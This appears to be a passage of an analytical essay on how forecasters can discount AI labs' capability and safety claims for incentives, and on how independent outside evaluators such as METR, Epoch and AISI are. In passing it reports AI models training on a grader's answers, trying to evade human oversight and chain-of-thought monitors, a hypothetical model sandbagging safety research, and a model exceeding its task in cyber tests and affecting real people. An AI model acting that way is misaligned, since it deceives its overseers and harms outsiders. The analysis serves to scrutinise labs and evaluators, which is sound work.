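Some of the record also supports the sceptic's argument that a lab with a better model would show it. OpenAI announced o3's FrontierMath score about four months before it released the model. Anthropic published Mythos Preview's scores while refusing to release the model generally, so a sceptic who expected the company to sell it would have been wrong. However, outsiders know about these two models only because the companies chose to talk about them. They wouldn't know about a model that a lab kept entirely secret,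 so we can't tell from these cases how often labs keep quiet.

Labs also have reasons for silence other than weakness. A model may be too expensive to offer until better chips arrive, although that would not stop a lab from publishing a score. Evidence of progress may help competitors, and Anthropic redacted much of what it had shown METR. Security is another reason. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), which compares what developers disclose about chemical and biological tests, suggests that developers may leave out example questions for fear of revealing something dangerous.

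These reasons weaken the sceptic's inference but don't reverse it. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a lab has a model far beyond anything it has announced. A lab without one has nothing to show. If the probability that a lab with one would have shown it by now is 0.8, silence lowers the forecaster's estimate to 8 per cent. If that probability is only 0.3, the estimate falls to 23 per cent. Silence could raise the estimate only if a lab with such a model would be quieter than a lab without one, which might happen if ordinary labs filled the gaps between releases with publicity and a lab with a breakthrough stopped doing so.

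The dispute is therefore mostly about how likely labs are to stay silent, and for how long. The sceptic's inference from silence is strongest when a lab has had a year to report a better result and has published weaker ones in the meantime. It is weak after only a few weeks, because a lab always needs some time between training a model and describing it. It is also stronger for a benchmark score than for details of how a model finds security flaws, which a responsible company might never publish.

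When a lab announces a model and then withholds it, as Anthropic did with Mythos, readers also have to interpret the decision to withhold. Believers can argue that a company loses sales by doing this, so it would seldom do it without a real concern. Sceptics can answer that withholding also keeps customers from discovering the model's faults, and that the lab loses few sales if the model is too expensive to serve widely. Withholding is evidence of unusual capability only if a lab would do it more often with a dangerous model than with an ordinary one. That seems likely, but a reader who suspects the sceptics are right about the lost sales should give the withholding little weight.

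Later releases can partly settle such a case. Claude Fable 5, the version of Mythos that Anthropic later made generally available, completed nearly twice as many of the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects as Claude Opus 4.8 did. That makes it harder to argue that Anthropic withheld an ordinary model to create mystery. It doesn't show that Mythos was as dangerous as Anthropic said, because freelance projects are a poor test of skill at breaking into software.

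Readers could infer more from a missing result if labs committed themselves beforehand. The study of chemical and biological tests recommends that developers publicly register in advance an indicative set of results that would signal a substantial increase in a model's risk. If a lab had also promised to report those results whatever they were, a missing one would be hard to excuse. However, a duty to publish everything could discourage testing. Dranove and Jin describe theoretical work in which firms that must disclose whatever they find respond by looking for less, as when a drug company runs fewer studies of side effects. A lab under such a duty might not run the tests it expected to do badly on.

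## Which way do labs' interests push their claims?

Grossman's apple seller always wants buyers to think the box is fuller than it is. It is harder to tell how powerful an AI lab wants its audience to think its models are, because a very powerful model pleases some of that audience and alarms others.

### Who rewards large claims, and who rewards modest ones

A lab has an obvious reason to talk up its progress to investors. Alphabet, which owns Google, plans to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure in 2026, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Shareholders will accept that spending more easily if they think Google's models are improving fast. Talking up progress can also help a lab attract customers, who want the best model, and sought-after researchers, who prefer to work at a leading lab.

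A lab that seems to be falling behind can lose all of them. In August 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, was "no longer a frontier lab", citing poor use of computing power and the departure of many staff who worked on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). The firm put the lab's chances of leading again at zero. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who was just taking over as the lab's chief, had a strong reason to want to prove this wrong.

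Regulators give labs a reason to understate instead, since they may ask more of a company whose model looks dangerous. Shareholders can sue a company that exaggerated its progress, while people harmed by a product can quote its maker's own warnings in court to show that the company knew of the danger. Labs also want to keep secrets from each other. According to METR, Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Redactions made for this reason can hide good news or bad, so a reader can't tell which is missing.

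A single release often addresses several of these audiences. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* describes the launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI said the model outperformed every rival, and its president, Greg Brockman, declared that the AGI era had begun. In the same launch material, OpenAI conceded that the model still sometimes tries to evade human oversight. A reader therefore has to judge the lab's motive separately for each statement.

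### Correcting a claim for its expected bias

Suppose two readers, Ruth and Sam, both expect a new model to manage 75 per cent of the routine programming jobs at an ordinary company. The lab announces that it manages 80 per cent. Each can correct the figure for the bias they expect and then move part of the way towards the result:

new estimate = prior + k × (claim − expected bias − prior)

The expected bias is the number of points by which the reader thinks the lab overstates the truth on average. It is negative if the reader expects an understatement. The weight k lies between 0 and 1. If the reader's uncertainties follow bell curves,

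k = V / (V + B + N)

where V is the variance (the square of the standard deviation) of the reader's prior estimate, B is the variance of the bias around its expected value, and N is the variance of any other error in the claim. With standard deviations of 10, 8 and 8 points, k is 100/228, or 0.44. If the reader knew the bias exactly, k would be 0.61. If the standard deviation of the bias were 20 points, k would be only 0.18, and the reader would barely move whatever the lab announced.

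Ruth and Sam both start with an estimate of 75 and give the lab's claim of 80 a weight of 0.44, but they move in opposite directions because they expect different biases. Ruth expects the lab to inflate its figure by 10 points, so she treats the claim as evidence for 70 and lowers her estimate to 75 + 0.44 × (70 − 75), or 72.8. Sam expects the lab to understate its figure by 5 points, perhaps because it is worried about regulators, so he treats the claim as evidence for 85 and raises his estimate to 79.4.

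Druckman and McGrath's weighted average could not produce this result, because it put the reader's new estimate between the old one and the reported one. The correction changes the figure that the reader averages with the old estimate. Ruth's estimate can fall without her thinking that the lab is wrong more often than right. She still counts a higher claim as better news, and an announcement of 90 per cent would have raised her estimate to 77.2. Her estimate falls because she would expect a boastful lab whose model really managed 75 per cent to announce 85.

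Any claim between 70 and 85 would have moved Ruth and Sam in opposite directions. People whose estimates start much further apart would usually move the same way. If Ruth had started at 60, the claim of 80 would have raised her estimate to 64.4 despite her suspicions. A claim can raise the higher estimate and lower the other only if the gap between the estimates is smaller than the gap between the biases the two readers expect, which is 15 points here. A strong sceptic about AI who thinks the labs exaggerate should therefore often become slightly less sceptical after an impressive announcement. A reader who already expected a great deal is more likely to be disappointed.

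Many people will not know which of the lab's interests had more influence on its claim. A reader who gives equal chances to Ruth's view and Sam's expects a bias of 2.5 points but is less certain of it, so k drops to about 0.35 and the estimate rises only to 75.9. Further statements from the same lab add little if they share the same bias. Ten claims averaging 80 would raise k only from 0.44 to 0.59, because averaging reduces the other errors but not the bias.

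### Warnings as advertising

The direction of the bias is especially hard to guess when a lab warns that its own model is dangerous. Marcus felt "played" by one such warning, the Mythos announcement. David Sacks, as the White House's adviser on AI, made a different charge in October 2025, accusing Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to bring about regulation that would suit it.

The best argument for this view is that a warning about a model's dangers is also a claim about its abilities. When a company says that its model could break into almost any computer, it tells security firms that they need the model and investors that nobody else has one as good. Such warnings also seldom deter customers, since a firm that buys a programming assistant loses nothing if the same model might help a stranger attack a power station.

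Sacks's charge could hold even if the model were unimpressive. Regulation usually costs a small company more, relative to its size, than a large one, so a leading lab might accept some inconvenience in return for fewer competitors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay setting out what AI legislation should contain and listing steps the company had taken on its own. Someone who shares Sacks's view will see the request for laws as an attempt to shape the market. The voluntary steps are better evidence of sincerity than the request, provided they placed a burden on Anthropic that its competitors didn't share.

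### Warnings as admissions

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, takes the warnings at face value. In his newsletter, Import AI (2025), he praised Google DeepMind for "being honest about the challenge of misalignment", the problem of AI systems pursuing aims that their makers didn't intend. He was perplexed that such statements from across the industry drew so little attention, and noted that some people took them for "galaxy brained marketing". Clark has an obvious interest in the matter, but one can argue that the warnings are sincere without relying on his word.

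Companies rarely advertise that they might lose control of their products. Such warnings give regulators a reason to act and critics something to quote, and they may frighten the public into opposing the whole industry. Owen and Bye (2026) point out in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that leading labs say they are building automated AI researchers, while many people, including the labs themselves, say that self-improving AI could be extremely dangerous. Together, those two statements sound like an argument for stopping the work, so a marketing department would be unlikely to pair them.

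A sceptic can reply that the warnings can't be hurting the labs much, because the labs haven't stopped developing AI. The labs usually answer that if they stopped, someone less careful would build AGI first. Their behaviour fits both views, so it has done little to settle the dispute.

The theory that labs' warnings are advertising is plausible for warnings about a model's power, which make the model look capable. Anthropic's statement that Mythos Preview could find unknown flaws in major operating systems is an example. The theory is much weaker for admissions of bad testing or poor control, such as Anthropic's report that the same model had trained on the answers its grader would use, because these embarrass the company and would not help sell the model.

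A speaker's motive is hardest to identify in forecasts of AGI. An executive who says that AGI is a few years away is telling investors that the company may soon be extremely valuable, and telling governments that they may soon face a serious danger. Both audiences hear the same forecast, so a forecaster can't infer the executive's motive from its wording or date.

### When an admission deserves extra credit

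A lab's admission of a fault can be stronger evidence than a boast. A lab may well hide a real fault, but it has little reason to invent one, so an admission can have a high likelihood ratio. American courts apply the same idea. They usually exclude second-hand statements, but they allow some that were so damaging to the speaker that a reasonable person wouldn't have made them without believing them.

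Suppose two readers each give a 20 per cent chance that a model has some dangerous property, and the lab would disclose the property 30 per cent of the time if the model had it. The first reader thinks the disclosure hurts the lab, and might put the chance that the lab would disclose the property if the model didn't have it at 1 per cent. A disclosure is then 30 times as likely if the model has the property, so this reader's estimate should rise from 20 per cent to 88 per cent. The second reader thinks the disclosure helps sales, and puts the chance of a false disclosure at 15 per cent. For this reader, a disclosure is only twice as likely if the model has the property, so the estimate should rise to only 33 per cent.

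Even if these readers agree on what the disclosure says and on how often labs conceal real problems, they will still disagree about how much credit to give it, because that depends on whether the lab gains by saying it, which is what they dispute. More disclosures of the same sort won't help, since each reader will apply the same assumption to the next one. In the formula for biased reports, the reader who thinks labs gain by reporting danger subtracts from a lab's account of the danger, as Ruth did, and the other adds to it, as Sam did.

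A disclosure isn't more credible just because it harms the lab. If the harm makes the lab ten times less likely to make the disclosure whether or not it is true, the ratio between those two likelihoods stays the same, so the disclosure is no stronger as evidence. The harm has to discourage false disclosures more than true ones, as it does when outsiders would find a real fault anyway. Fear of exposure makes an admission easier to believe, because it raises the chance that the lab would speak if the fault were real. But it also makes the admission weaker evidence that the lab is candid, because a secretive lab in the same position would have spoken too.

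Readers should be slow to believe a lab's favorable claims just because it also admits faults. If admitting small faults made readers believe larger claims, labs would have an incentive to do it, and a shrewd company would choose faults its customers didn't mind.

### Google DeepMind in October and November

In October 2026 Google published the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* on its new model. The section on the risks of automating AI research lists two findings. The first is that there was "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", and the second is that AI was automating some parts of the work but humans remained involved. Decrypt, a news site, reported that Google credited Argon's unusually high capability score to more computing power and organisational investment.

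*DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports on an interview with Kavukcuoglu that the Financial Times published on 29 November. He called recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI to help build its successors, a major factor in both the quality of Google's recent models and the speed of their release. Google had released four versions of Gemini 4 in five weeks. Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the process ran without people, and said that human oversight would continue.

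The statements are easier to reconcile than they look. Three of the four models came out after Argon, so he may have been describing newer work. AI could also have been a major factor in Google's gains without making them come faster than before, for instance if it made up for the staff departures SemiAnalysis had noticed. "Self-improvement" can also mean very little. The News International's definition includes AI helping scientists debug its successors, which Google's own figures had already shown. According to the safety report, AI wrote over 75 per cent of the lab's production code, but about 88 per cent of code changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from people. Argon remains awkward, because Google had attributed its high score to other causes.

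The audiences differed as well. The October finding appeared in a risk assessment, where a large speed-up would have been a reason for concern. The finding spared Google some questions from regulators, but it gave investors and recruits no sign that the lab was catching up with rivals who spoke of rapid acceleration. On 13 October, *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presented the model to customers as "built to solve your hardest problems", which doesn't contradict the safety report but shows which message Google thought would sell.

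The November remark suited a new chief whose lab had just had a bad summer. It carried little risk for him because "a major factor" is too vague for anyone to prove false, though it may have drawn attention from people who want governments to ban self-improving AI. It deserves less weight than the October finding, which at least came with figures and a stated question.

Correcting the October report and the November interview for their audiences can bring them much closer together. Suppose a forecaster takes the report to mean that AI made Google's research 1.1 times as fast, and the interview to mean 1.6 times. If the forecaster expects Google to understate the figure by 0.2 in a risk report and exaggerate it by 0.2 in an interview, the corrected figures are 1.3 and 1.4. Someone who expects Google to exaggerate by 0.2 everywhere would get 0.9 and 1.4, and might accuse it of contradicting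 itself. Someone who expects it to understate by 0.2 everywhere would get 1.3 and 1.8, and suspect it of hiding something. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show that assuming a company has one fixed bias can make it look dishonest when it may only have been addressing two audiences.

Evidence from elsewhere makes either statement believable. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving at roughly twice the earlier rate (range about 1.3 to 3), and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. It would therefore not be surprising if AI had made a real contribution at Google too, though Google may have been behind Anthropic. Owen and Bye tested whether leading models could invent a training technique as good as one that researchers had recently published. The best attempt achieved 15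 per cent of the researchers' improvement after using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, which supports Google's statement that people still do much of the work.

### What OpenAI admitted

Two of OpenAI's safety posts from the second half of 2026 contain admissions that are more believable than the conclusions beside them. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, described how a model trained for very long tasks failed, when staff used it, in ways that the company's existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests and added monitoring before restoring limited access. It concluded that the experience "reinforced the value of iterative deployment", its long-standing practice of releasing systems gradually and learning from their use. The account of the failures is believable because it reflects badly on OpenAI's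 tests. The conclusion is weaker evidence because OpenAI would have liked to draw it anyway, and a critic could as easily conclude that the model should have stayed switched off for longer.

In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also mixed admission with reassurance. It wrote that models of this class "could evade our CoT monitors under adversarial conditions", referring to the systems that read the models' written reasoning. It added that most of the evidence came from tests in which it had told the model to evade the monitors, and that Astra was less likely overall than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to break safety and security restrictions. A reader can consistently trust the admission about evasion more than the comparison with Sol, because only the comparison helps to sell Astra.

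A lab could also admit a problem without offering any reassurance. For example, it might disclose that a model already on sale had quietly done worse work on safety research than on other research, and that the lab's monitors had mostly missed it.

Admitting that a model deliberately held back on a task would hurt the lab's business, because any customer could wonder whether it was holding back on their work too. The disclosure would also make the lab look candid, and some people may be impressed by a model sophisticated enough to choose which work to do well. Still, it is hard to imagine a sales team making up this flaw. Even a reader who thinks most danger warnings are advertising should put the chance of a false disclosure very low here, so readers who trust labs' warnings and readers who don't could largely agree about this one.

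They may still disagree about what OpenAI left unsaid, but not in a way that casts doubt on the gap itself. A reader who expects labs to play down their faults will suspect that the true gap is wider than six points, or that Astra also underperforms on work that nobody has compared. One who expects them to dramatize those faults will wonder whether OpenAI chose the tasks that showed the largest effect.

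Such a disclosure would matter less to an AGI forecast than its alarming content suggests. If a model fell short only on safety research, forecasters would have little reason to expect AI to contribute less to building more capable systems, though they might start to ask whether other disappointing results came from a model that wasn't trying. A lab's admission about its model's behaviour is also weak evidence of how close AGI is. Believing OpenAI's statement that Astra could evade its monitors is no reason to believe Brockman's announcement of the AGI era. He had plenty to gain from it, and there is no agreed test that could show he was wrong.

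## Can outside evaluators settle the matter?

Readers who disagree about a lab's motives can ask outside evaluators to check its claims. Evaluators differ in how much of a model they can see, who pays them and who decides what they may publish. These differences affect how much more readers should trust the lab's claims when an evaluator agrees with them.

### Who does the testing and who pays

The best-known rankings come from organisations that use AI models much as a customer would. Artificial Analysis, a company that earns money from subscriptions and private benchmarking, compares models' quality, speed and price. ARC Prize, a nonprofit funded by donations, sets puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for AI, and keeps some of them secret. LMArena lets anyone type a question, shows two anonymous answers and asks which is better, then turns the votes into a rating for each model.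 It started as a research project at Berkeley and became a company in 2025, when it raised $100 million in a round led by the University of California's investment office and Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has also invested in OpenAI.

Epoch AI relies mainly on donations. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists about $48 million from the grant-maker Coefficient Giving since 2022, nearly half of it in October 2026. It also lists work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. Epoch says it considers whether it will have full editorial independence before accepting such work. It also says it invests some of its funds in semiconductor and AI shares.

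METR, which often works inside the labs, says it has never accepted funding from AI companies. Foundations and individual donors pay for most of its work, and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. But the companies give METR large amounts of free access to their models, for research as well as evaluations. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, posting as elizabethbarnes, once listed this access and METR's openness to donations from individual lab employees as conflicting incentives. METR has since stopped accepting those donations.

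Taxpayers fund the government testers, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). AISI also helps fund METR, and METR has paid or otherwise engaged Epoch to build a software benchmark. These links are probably harmless, but they mean that favourable reports from AISI, METR and Epoch may not be three independent pieces of evidence.

### When a second opinion repeats the first

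The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes a review by Claude, Anthropic's own AI model, of the company's misalignment assessment. Few readers would consider that review independent. Most cases are less obvious, and a small calculation shows how much they matter.

Suppose a lab and an evaluator both report on whether a capability is real. A sound report is positive with probability 0.75 if the capability is real and 0.25 if it is not, so a positive one has a likelihood ratio of 3. If the evaluator works independently, two positive reports have a ratio of 9. Now suppose that the evaluator merely echoes the lab with probability e, and otherwise does sound work of its own. Once the lab has reported a success, the evaluator's agreement has

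likelihood ratio = (e + 0.75(1 − e)) / (e + 0.25(1 − e))

The table shows the effect on a reader who starts at 20 per cent and has already risen to 43 on the lab's word.

| Chance that the evaluator echoes the lab | Ratio of the evaluator's agreement | Ratio of both reports | Belief after both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0 | 9.0 | 69% |
| 20% | 2.0 | 6.0 | 60% |
| 50% | 1.4 | 4.2 | 51% |
| 80% | 1.1 | 3.4 | 46% |
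| 100% | 1.0 | 3.0 | 43% |

Two readers who agreed about everything except the evaluator's independence could therefore end 23 points apart after a test meant to settle their argument. Adding evaluators would help, but if each had a separate 80 per cent chance of repeating the lab's claim, it would take about ten to provide as much evidence as one independent evaluator.

An evaluator can echo a lab without being dishonest. One who uses the lab's questions will inherit any mistakes in the answer key, and one who reads only the documents the lab selected may reach the lab's conclusion in good faith. The evaluator and the lab may also share assumptions about what a test means. An evaluator can therefore be independent on one claim and not on another. Epoch's reruns of GPQA Diamond were good evidence that labs had reported their scores accurately, but if the questions were a poor guide to scientific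 ability, Epoch and the labs would have made the same mistake.

Disagreement, by contrast, is equally strong evidence however likely the evaluator is to echo the lab, provided e is below 1. An evaluator contradicts the lab only when it isn't echoing, so the chance of an echo reduces the probability of a negative report by the same factor whether or not the capability is real, and the ratio stays at one third. Both readers' estimates would fall from 43 per cent back to 20, however little one of them trusted the evaluator's agreement. A reader can therefore coherently take an evaluator's criticism seriously while giving little weight to its praise, as long as the evaluator has no other reason to criticise.

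Contradicting the lab is also evidence that an evaluator is independent. An evaluator who echoes the lab 80 per cent of the time is only a fifth as likely to contradict it as one who never echoes it. A reader who thought the two kinds of evaluator equally likely should be 83 per cent confident of full independence after one disagreement. But an evaluator who wants to look independent might criticise small things and agree about large ones, so a disagreement counts only if it concerns something that matters to the lab.

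### FrontierMath and the leaderboard

OpenAI paid Epoch to develop FrontierMath, but the public learned of this only around the time OpenAI announced o3's score in December 2024. Some of the mathematicians who wrote problems for the test had not known either. Critics objected that OpenAI had bought an advantage on a test it was using to advertise its model.

Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, replied in January 2025 that Epoch had made a mistake by not being more open. He said Epoch's contract had prevented it from disclosing the arrangement earlier. OpenAI had access to many of the problems and solutions but had agreed verbally not to train its models on them. Epoch was also withholding some material to check the results, and it later described a set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive.

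A verbal promise does little to reassure someone who already doubts OpenAI, but a held-out set can test whether OpenAI kept it. If OpenAI had trained on the solutions it had, the model should do worse on problems whose solutions OpenAI didn't have. But 50 problems make a weak test. For a model that solves about a quarter of the problems, the difference between its scores on 250 ordinary problems and 50 held-out ones has a standard error of nearly 7 points, so the gap would have to reach about 13 points to be statistically significant. Such a set could expose wholesale copying, but it might miss training that raised the score by a few points.

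Funding also affected Epoch's later conduct less than the critics might have feared, since Epoch published a much lower score for the released o3 than its client, OpenAI, had announced. Epoch has continued to work for OpenAI, and its listed engagements for 2026 include an audit of FrontierMath's data for OpenAI and an evaluation of an AI mathematician on the same benchmark for Google DeepMind. Having rival clients gives Epoch a reason not to favour one of them, but it could still be lenient with all of them.

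The dispute over LMArena was about companies' access to the ranking. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025) reported that a few large companies could test many private versions of a model on the site and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4. The paper also estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data from users' votes, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received less than a third. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which makes competing models.

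LMArena replied that the paper contained factual errors, that any developer could test privately, and that a company that chose to test less had not been treated unfairly. It considered private testing a useful way for developers to learn which version people preferred.

Whether private testing distorts a ranking depends on why the winning version scored highest. Suppose all 27 versions were equally good and chance moved each rating by about 8 points. The highest-rated one would on average be rated 16 points too high, which would predict that it wins 52 per cent of votes against an equally good model. New votes on the published version would gradually remove that advantage, but not one that came from tuning a version to voters' tastes, because voters do prefer that version. LMArena can fairly say that such a model deserves its rating, and so can the critics that the rating shows less about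 the model's abilities than readers suppose. A forecaster interested in AGI should side with the critics here, since a pleasant manner has little to do with how soon AI will match people at most cognitive work.

### More access, less for readers to see

Public tests can't answer some questions, such as how much AI is speeding up research inside a lab. In September 2026 the heads of several AI companies called for outside evaluators to be embedded in their companies, with access to internal systems and staff. *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), from the American think tank Brookings, is about how to make sure this access produces useful results.

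Evaluators have a good case for wanting earlier access to models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders used to test mostly the final version of a model, shortly before release, although serious problems can arise during training or internal use. Apollo had a stake in the argument because it hoped to become an embedded evaluator. Still, someone who sees only a finished model can't easily tell how fast the company is improving the next one.

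Evaluators with access gain evidence that readers receive only if the evaluators can share it. The terms of recent assessments vary in how much sharing they allow.

| Assessment | What the evaluator could see | What the company could remove |
|---|---|---|
| METR on Anthropic's misalignment risk, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Anything, including the whole review |
| METR on AI research at Anthropic, November 2026 | The private risk report and extensive other internal data | Any non-public information |
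| Apollo on OpenAI, from November 2026 | Selected models, training records and monitoring data, and conversations with researchers | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July. The reviewers' best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because the safeguards or the alignment training were good. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

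Anthropic could have vetoed this review, but let METR publish it without redactions. That counts in the company's favour, though it had less reason to block a review that agreed with its main conclusion. Both supporters and critics of the lab can quote the review, because it accepted the conclusion but complained about the evidence. METR agreed because models in July still lacked some dangerous abilities, which gives forecasters mild evidence against the very shortest timelines.

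A veto does less damage than it seems to when everyone knows that a review is under way. In the model above, a favourable review would still have a likelihood ratio of 3, because the lab would have let it through anyway, and readers could treat silence as a bad sign. A veto does more damage when a lab can commission reviews secretly. If the lab hired five independent reviewers and published only favourable findings, it would be almost certain to get at least one for a true claim, but would also have a 76 per cent chance of getting one for a false claim. A published favourable review would then have a likelihood ratio of only 1.3. Announcing each assessment before it begins would prevent this.

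METR had agreed to the October review under older terms. Five days before the review appeared, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a METR team and said that METR would publish its results. According to the Japanese editor Kanehiro Akinai (春夏冬, 2026), Anthropic gave six METR staff company hardware and workspace, and could not veto publication of their risk analysis. METR could also tell readers when Anthropic had used its right to redact and whether the missing material affected the findings.

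Yet Anthropic withheld more of METR's work once METR had greater access. It removed nothing from the October review, which drew on a single report, but heavily redacted METR's November report on AI research. Anthropic argues that it can't publish everything because some information would help malicious actors or competitors, and that evaluators can instead share evidence and reasoned conclusions. This is a reasonable compromise, but when readers can't examine the evidence for a conclusion, they are relying on testimony and have to judge METR's reliability much as they previously judged Anthropic's.

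Publishing the evidence might not have ended the argument either. METR reports that much of the redacted material had "multiple plausible interpretations", and that Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain about it too. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing for herself, warns against using the words "verifying" and "auditing" when there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might try to escape human control. An evaluator who wants to know whether a lab's research has doubled in speed must first decide what "speed" means, whereas a bank's auditor can compare the accounts with agreed rules.

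The lab may also have set the standard that outside evaluators apply. Anthropic's August report lists a revised threshold for the automation of AI research among the recent changes to the company's safety policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models available on 15 July had been low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This disagreement matters to forecasters because it suggests that AI may have been contributing more to research than Anthropic's assessment against the threshold implied.

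Evaluators can change what a company publishes, too. In May, METR (2026) released two versions of its review of Anthropic's February risk report, the original and one that accounted for changes Anthropic was expected to make to its public report. Each came with an account of the review process and of the differences between the versions. Readers could therefore see how the company had responded to criticism, which a single polished review would have hidden.

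OpenAI signed agreements with four embedded assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of organisations but complained that they were given less than the employee-level access Sam Altman, the chief executive, had promised in September. METR, for example, can set its own priorities, but only within one selected training run and the access it has agreed with OpenAI.

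Under its terms, Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally attests to the statement or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. This is useful to outside readers, who can then treat the refusal as Milgrom's buyer treats a salesman who is plainly hiding data.

### How independent is independent enough?

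In September, the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, set out its own conditions in *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which more than 100 people signed. The Forum calls for evaluators to have full editorial control and to refuse payment that depends on their findings. It also says AI companies should not own or govern evaluators, or have other significant business with them. Anthropic's choice of the consultancy Accenture as another evaluator looks doubtful by that last standard, because the two companies already had a large commercial partnership.

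In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the Forum's detailed guidelines leave out most of what other fields would count as a conflict. The employment question covers only whether staff on the evaluation work for the company or a direct competitor at the same time. The journal PNAS, by comparison, considers competing interests from the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman found that one member of the METR team assessing Anthropic had been discussing a job there, yet the form recorded "No" under simultaneous employment. Someone who had recently left OpenAI also worked on METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered OpenAI and three other companies.

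These examples show that the rules could miss a biased evaluator, but not that anyone changed a finding. METR disclosed the job discussions itself, which is how Bak-Coleman could cite them, and a former employee may be harder on a company than a stranger. People who understand frontier models well enough to test them have often worked at a lab, so a strict rule could leave few qualified candidates. Because evaluators may be unable to avoid recent ties, they have a reason to publish them, which is easy to do.

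Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four assessors, is an example of how hard it can be to tell which way business ties would bias an assessor. Anthropic invested in it in 2025. According to a report that Mowshowitz repeats, OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire declined. Its assessment is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks much like contract work. An outsider might reasonably expect Goodfire to favor OpenAI, favor Anthropic, or be unaffected by its ties to either.

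In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) objects more broadly that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that it has no authority Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some lab staff. Gyges notes that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest.

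Anthropic does have the authority to decide whether METR gets access, but this matters more for preventing harm than for informing readers. If Anthropic withdrew access after a harsh report, the public would at least know. But an evaluator who feared losing access might soften the report, and nobody outside could tell.

Evaluators may share untested assumptions with the labs through social ties, a problem that has little to do with favouring a company. METR's stated mission is based on the view that AI will probably do most of what people can do at some point and that humanity could lose control of it, and many people at the labs agree. If METR's staff also shared the labs' assumptions about how fast AI is advancing, METR and a lab could agree about the pace without either having checked it. A sceptic about short timelines can therefore discount METR's findings of rapid progress somewhat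 without accusing it of favouring Anthropic. For the same reason, the sceptic can't treat METR's suggestion that the July models had crossed a warning threshold as a contradiction from a neutral party. However, someone who thinks METR is alarmist should give extra weight to its judgement that the models' abilities were limited.

### Governments that can ask or insist

Government testers don't need to win customers or donors, but in the United States they still need the labs' cooperation. Claims Journal's *Google, Microsoft to Give US Agency Early Access to AI Models* (2026) reports that Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May to let CAISI review their models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic already allowed this, and had renegotiated their agreements to fit President Trump's AI policy. The new agreements brought all five major American labs into the programme, which is voluntary, according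 to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

Congress had not settled the centre's long-term legal status, according to PYMNTS, so the centre still depends on the administration, even though it doesn't depend on any company. The White House might prefer flattering results if it wanted to show American AI leading the world, or alarming ones if it wanted to restrict exports. Readers can't check for either bias, because the government has disclosed little about how the tests work. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to share information about its wider framework for testing models before release. Forecasters can learn almost nothing about a model's abilities from the fact that it passed secret tests, since nobody outside knows what would have counted as failing.

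Britain's AISI has published results that embarrassed a lab. In August it reported on cybersecurity tests of Claude Mythos 5, in which the model was supposed to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the task and affected real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, as was then its standard practice, and the safeguards Anthropic uses on its general releases were off.

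The report is easier to believe because the incident also embarrassed AISI, whose own test had let the model reach outsiders. AISI also published first, so it was not repeating the lab's account. Anthropic followed in October with an analysis of the transcripts, alongside a further report from AISI. As with o3, forecasters should remember that ordinary customers would use a different version, in this case one with safeguards.

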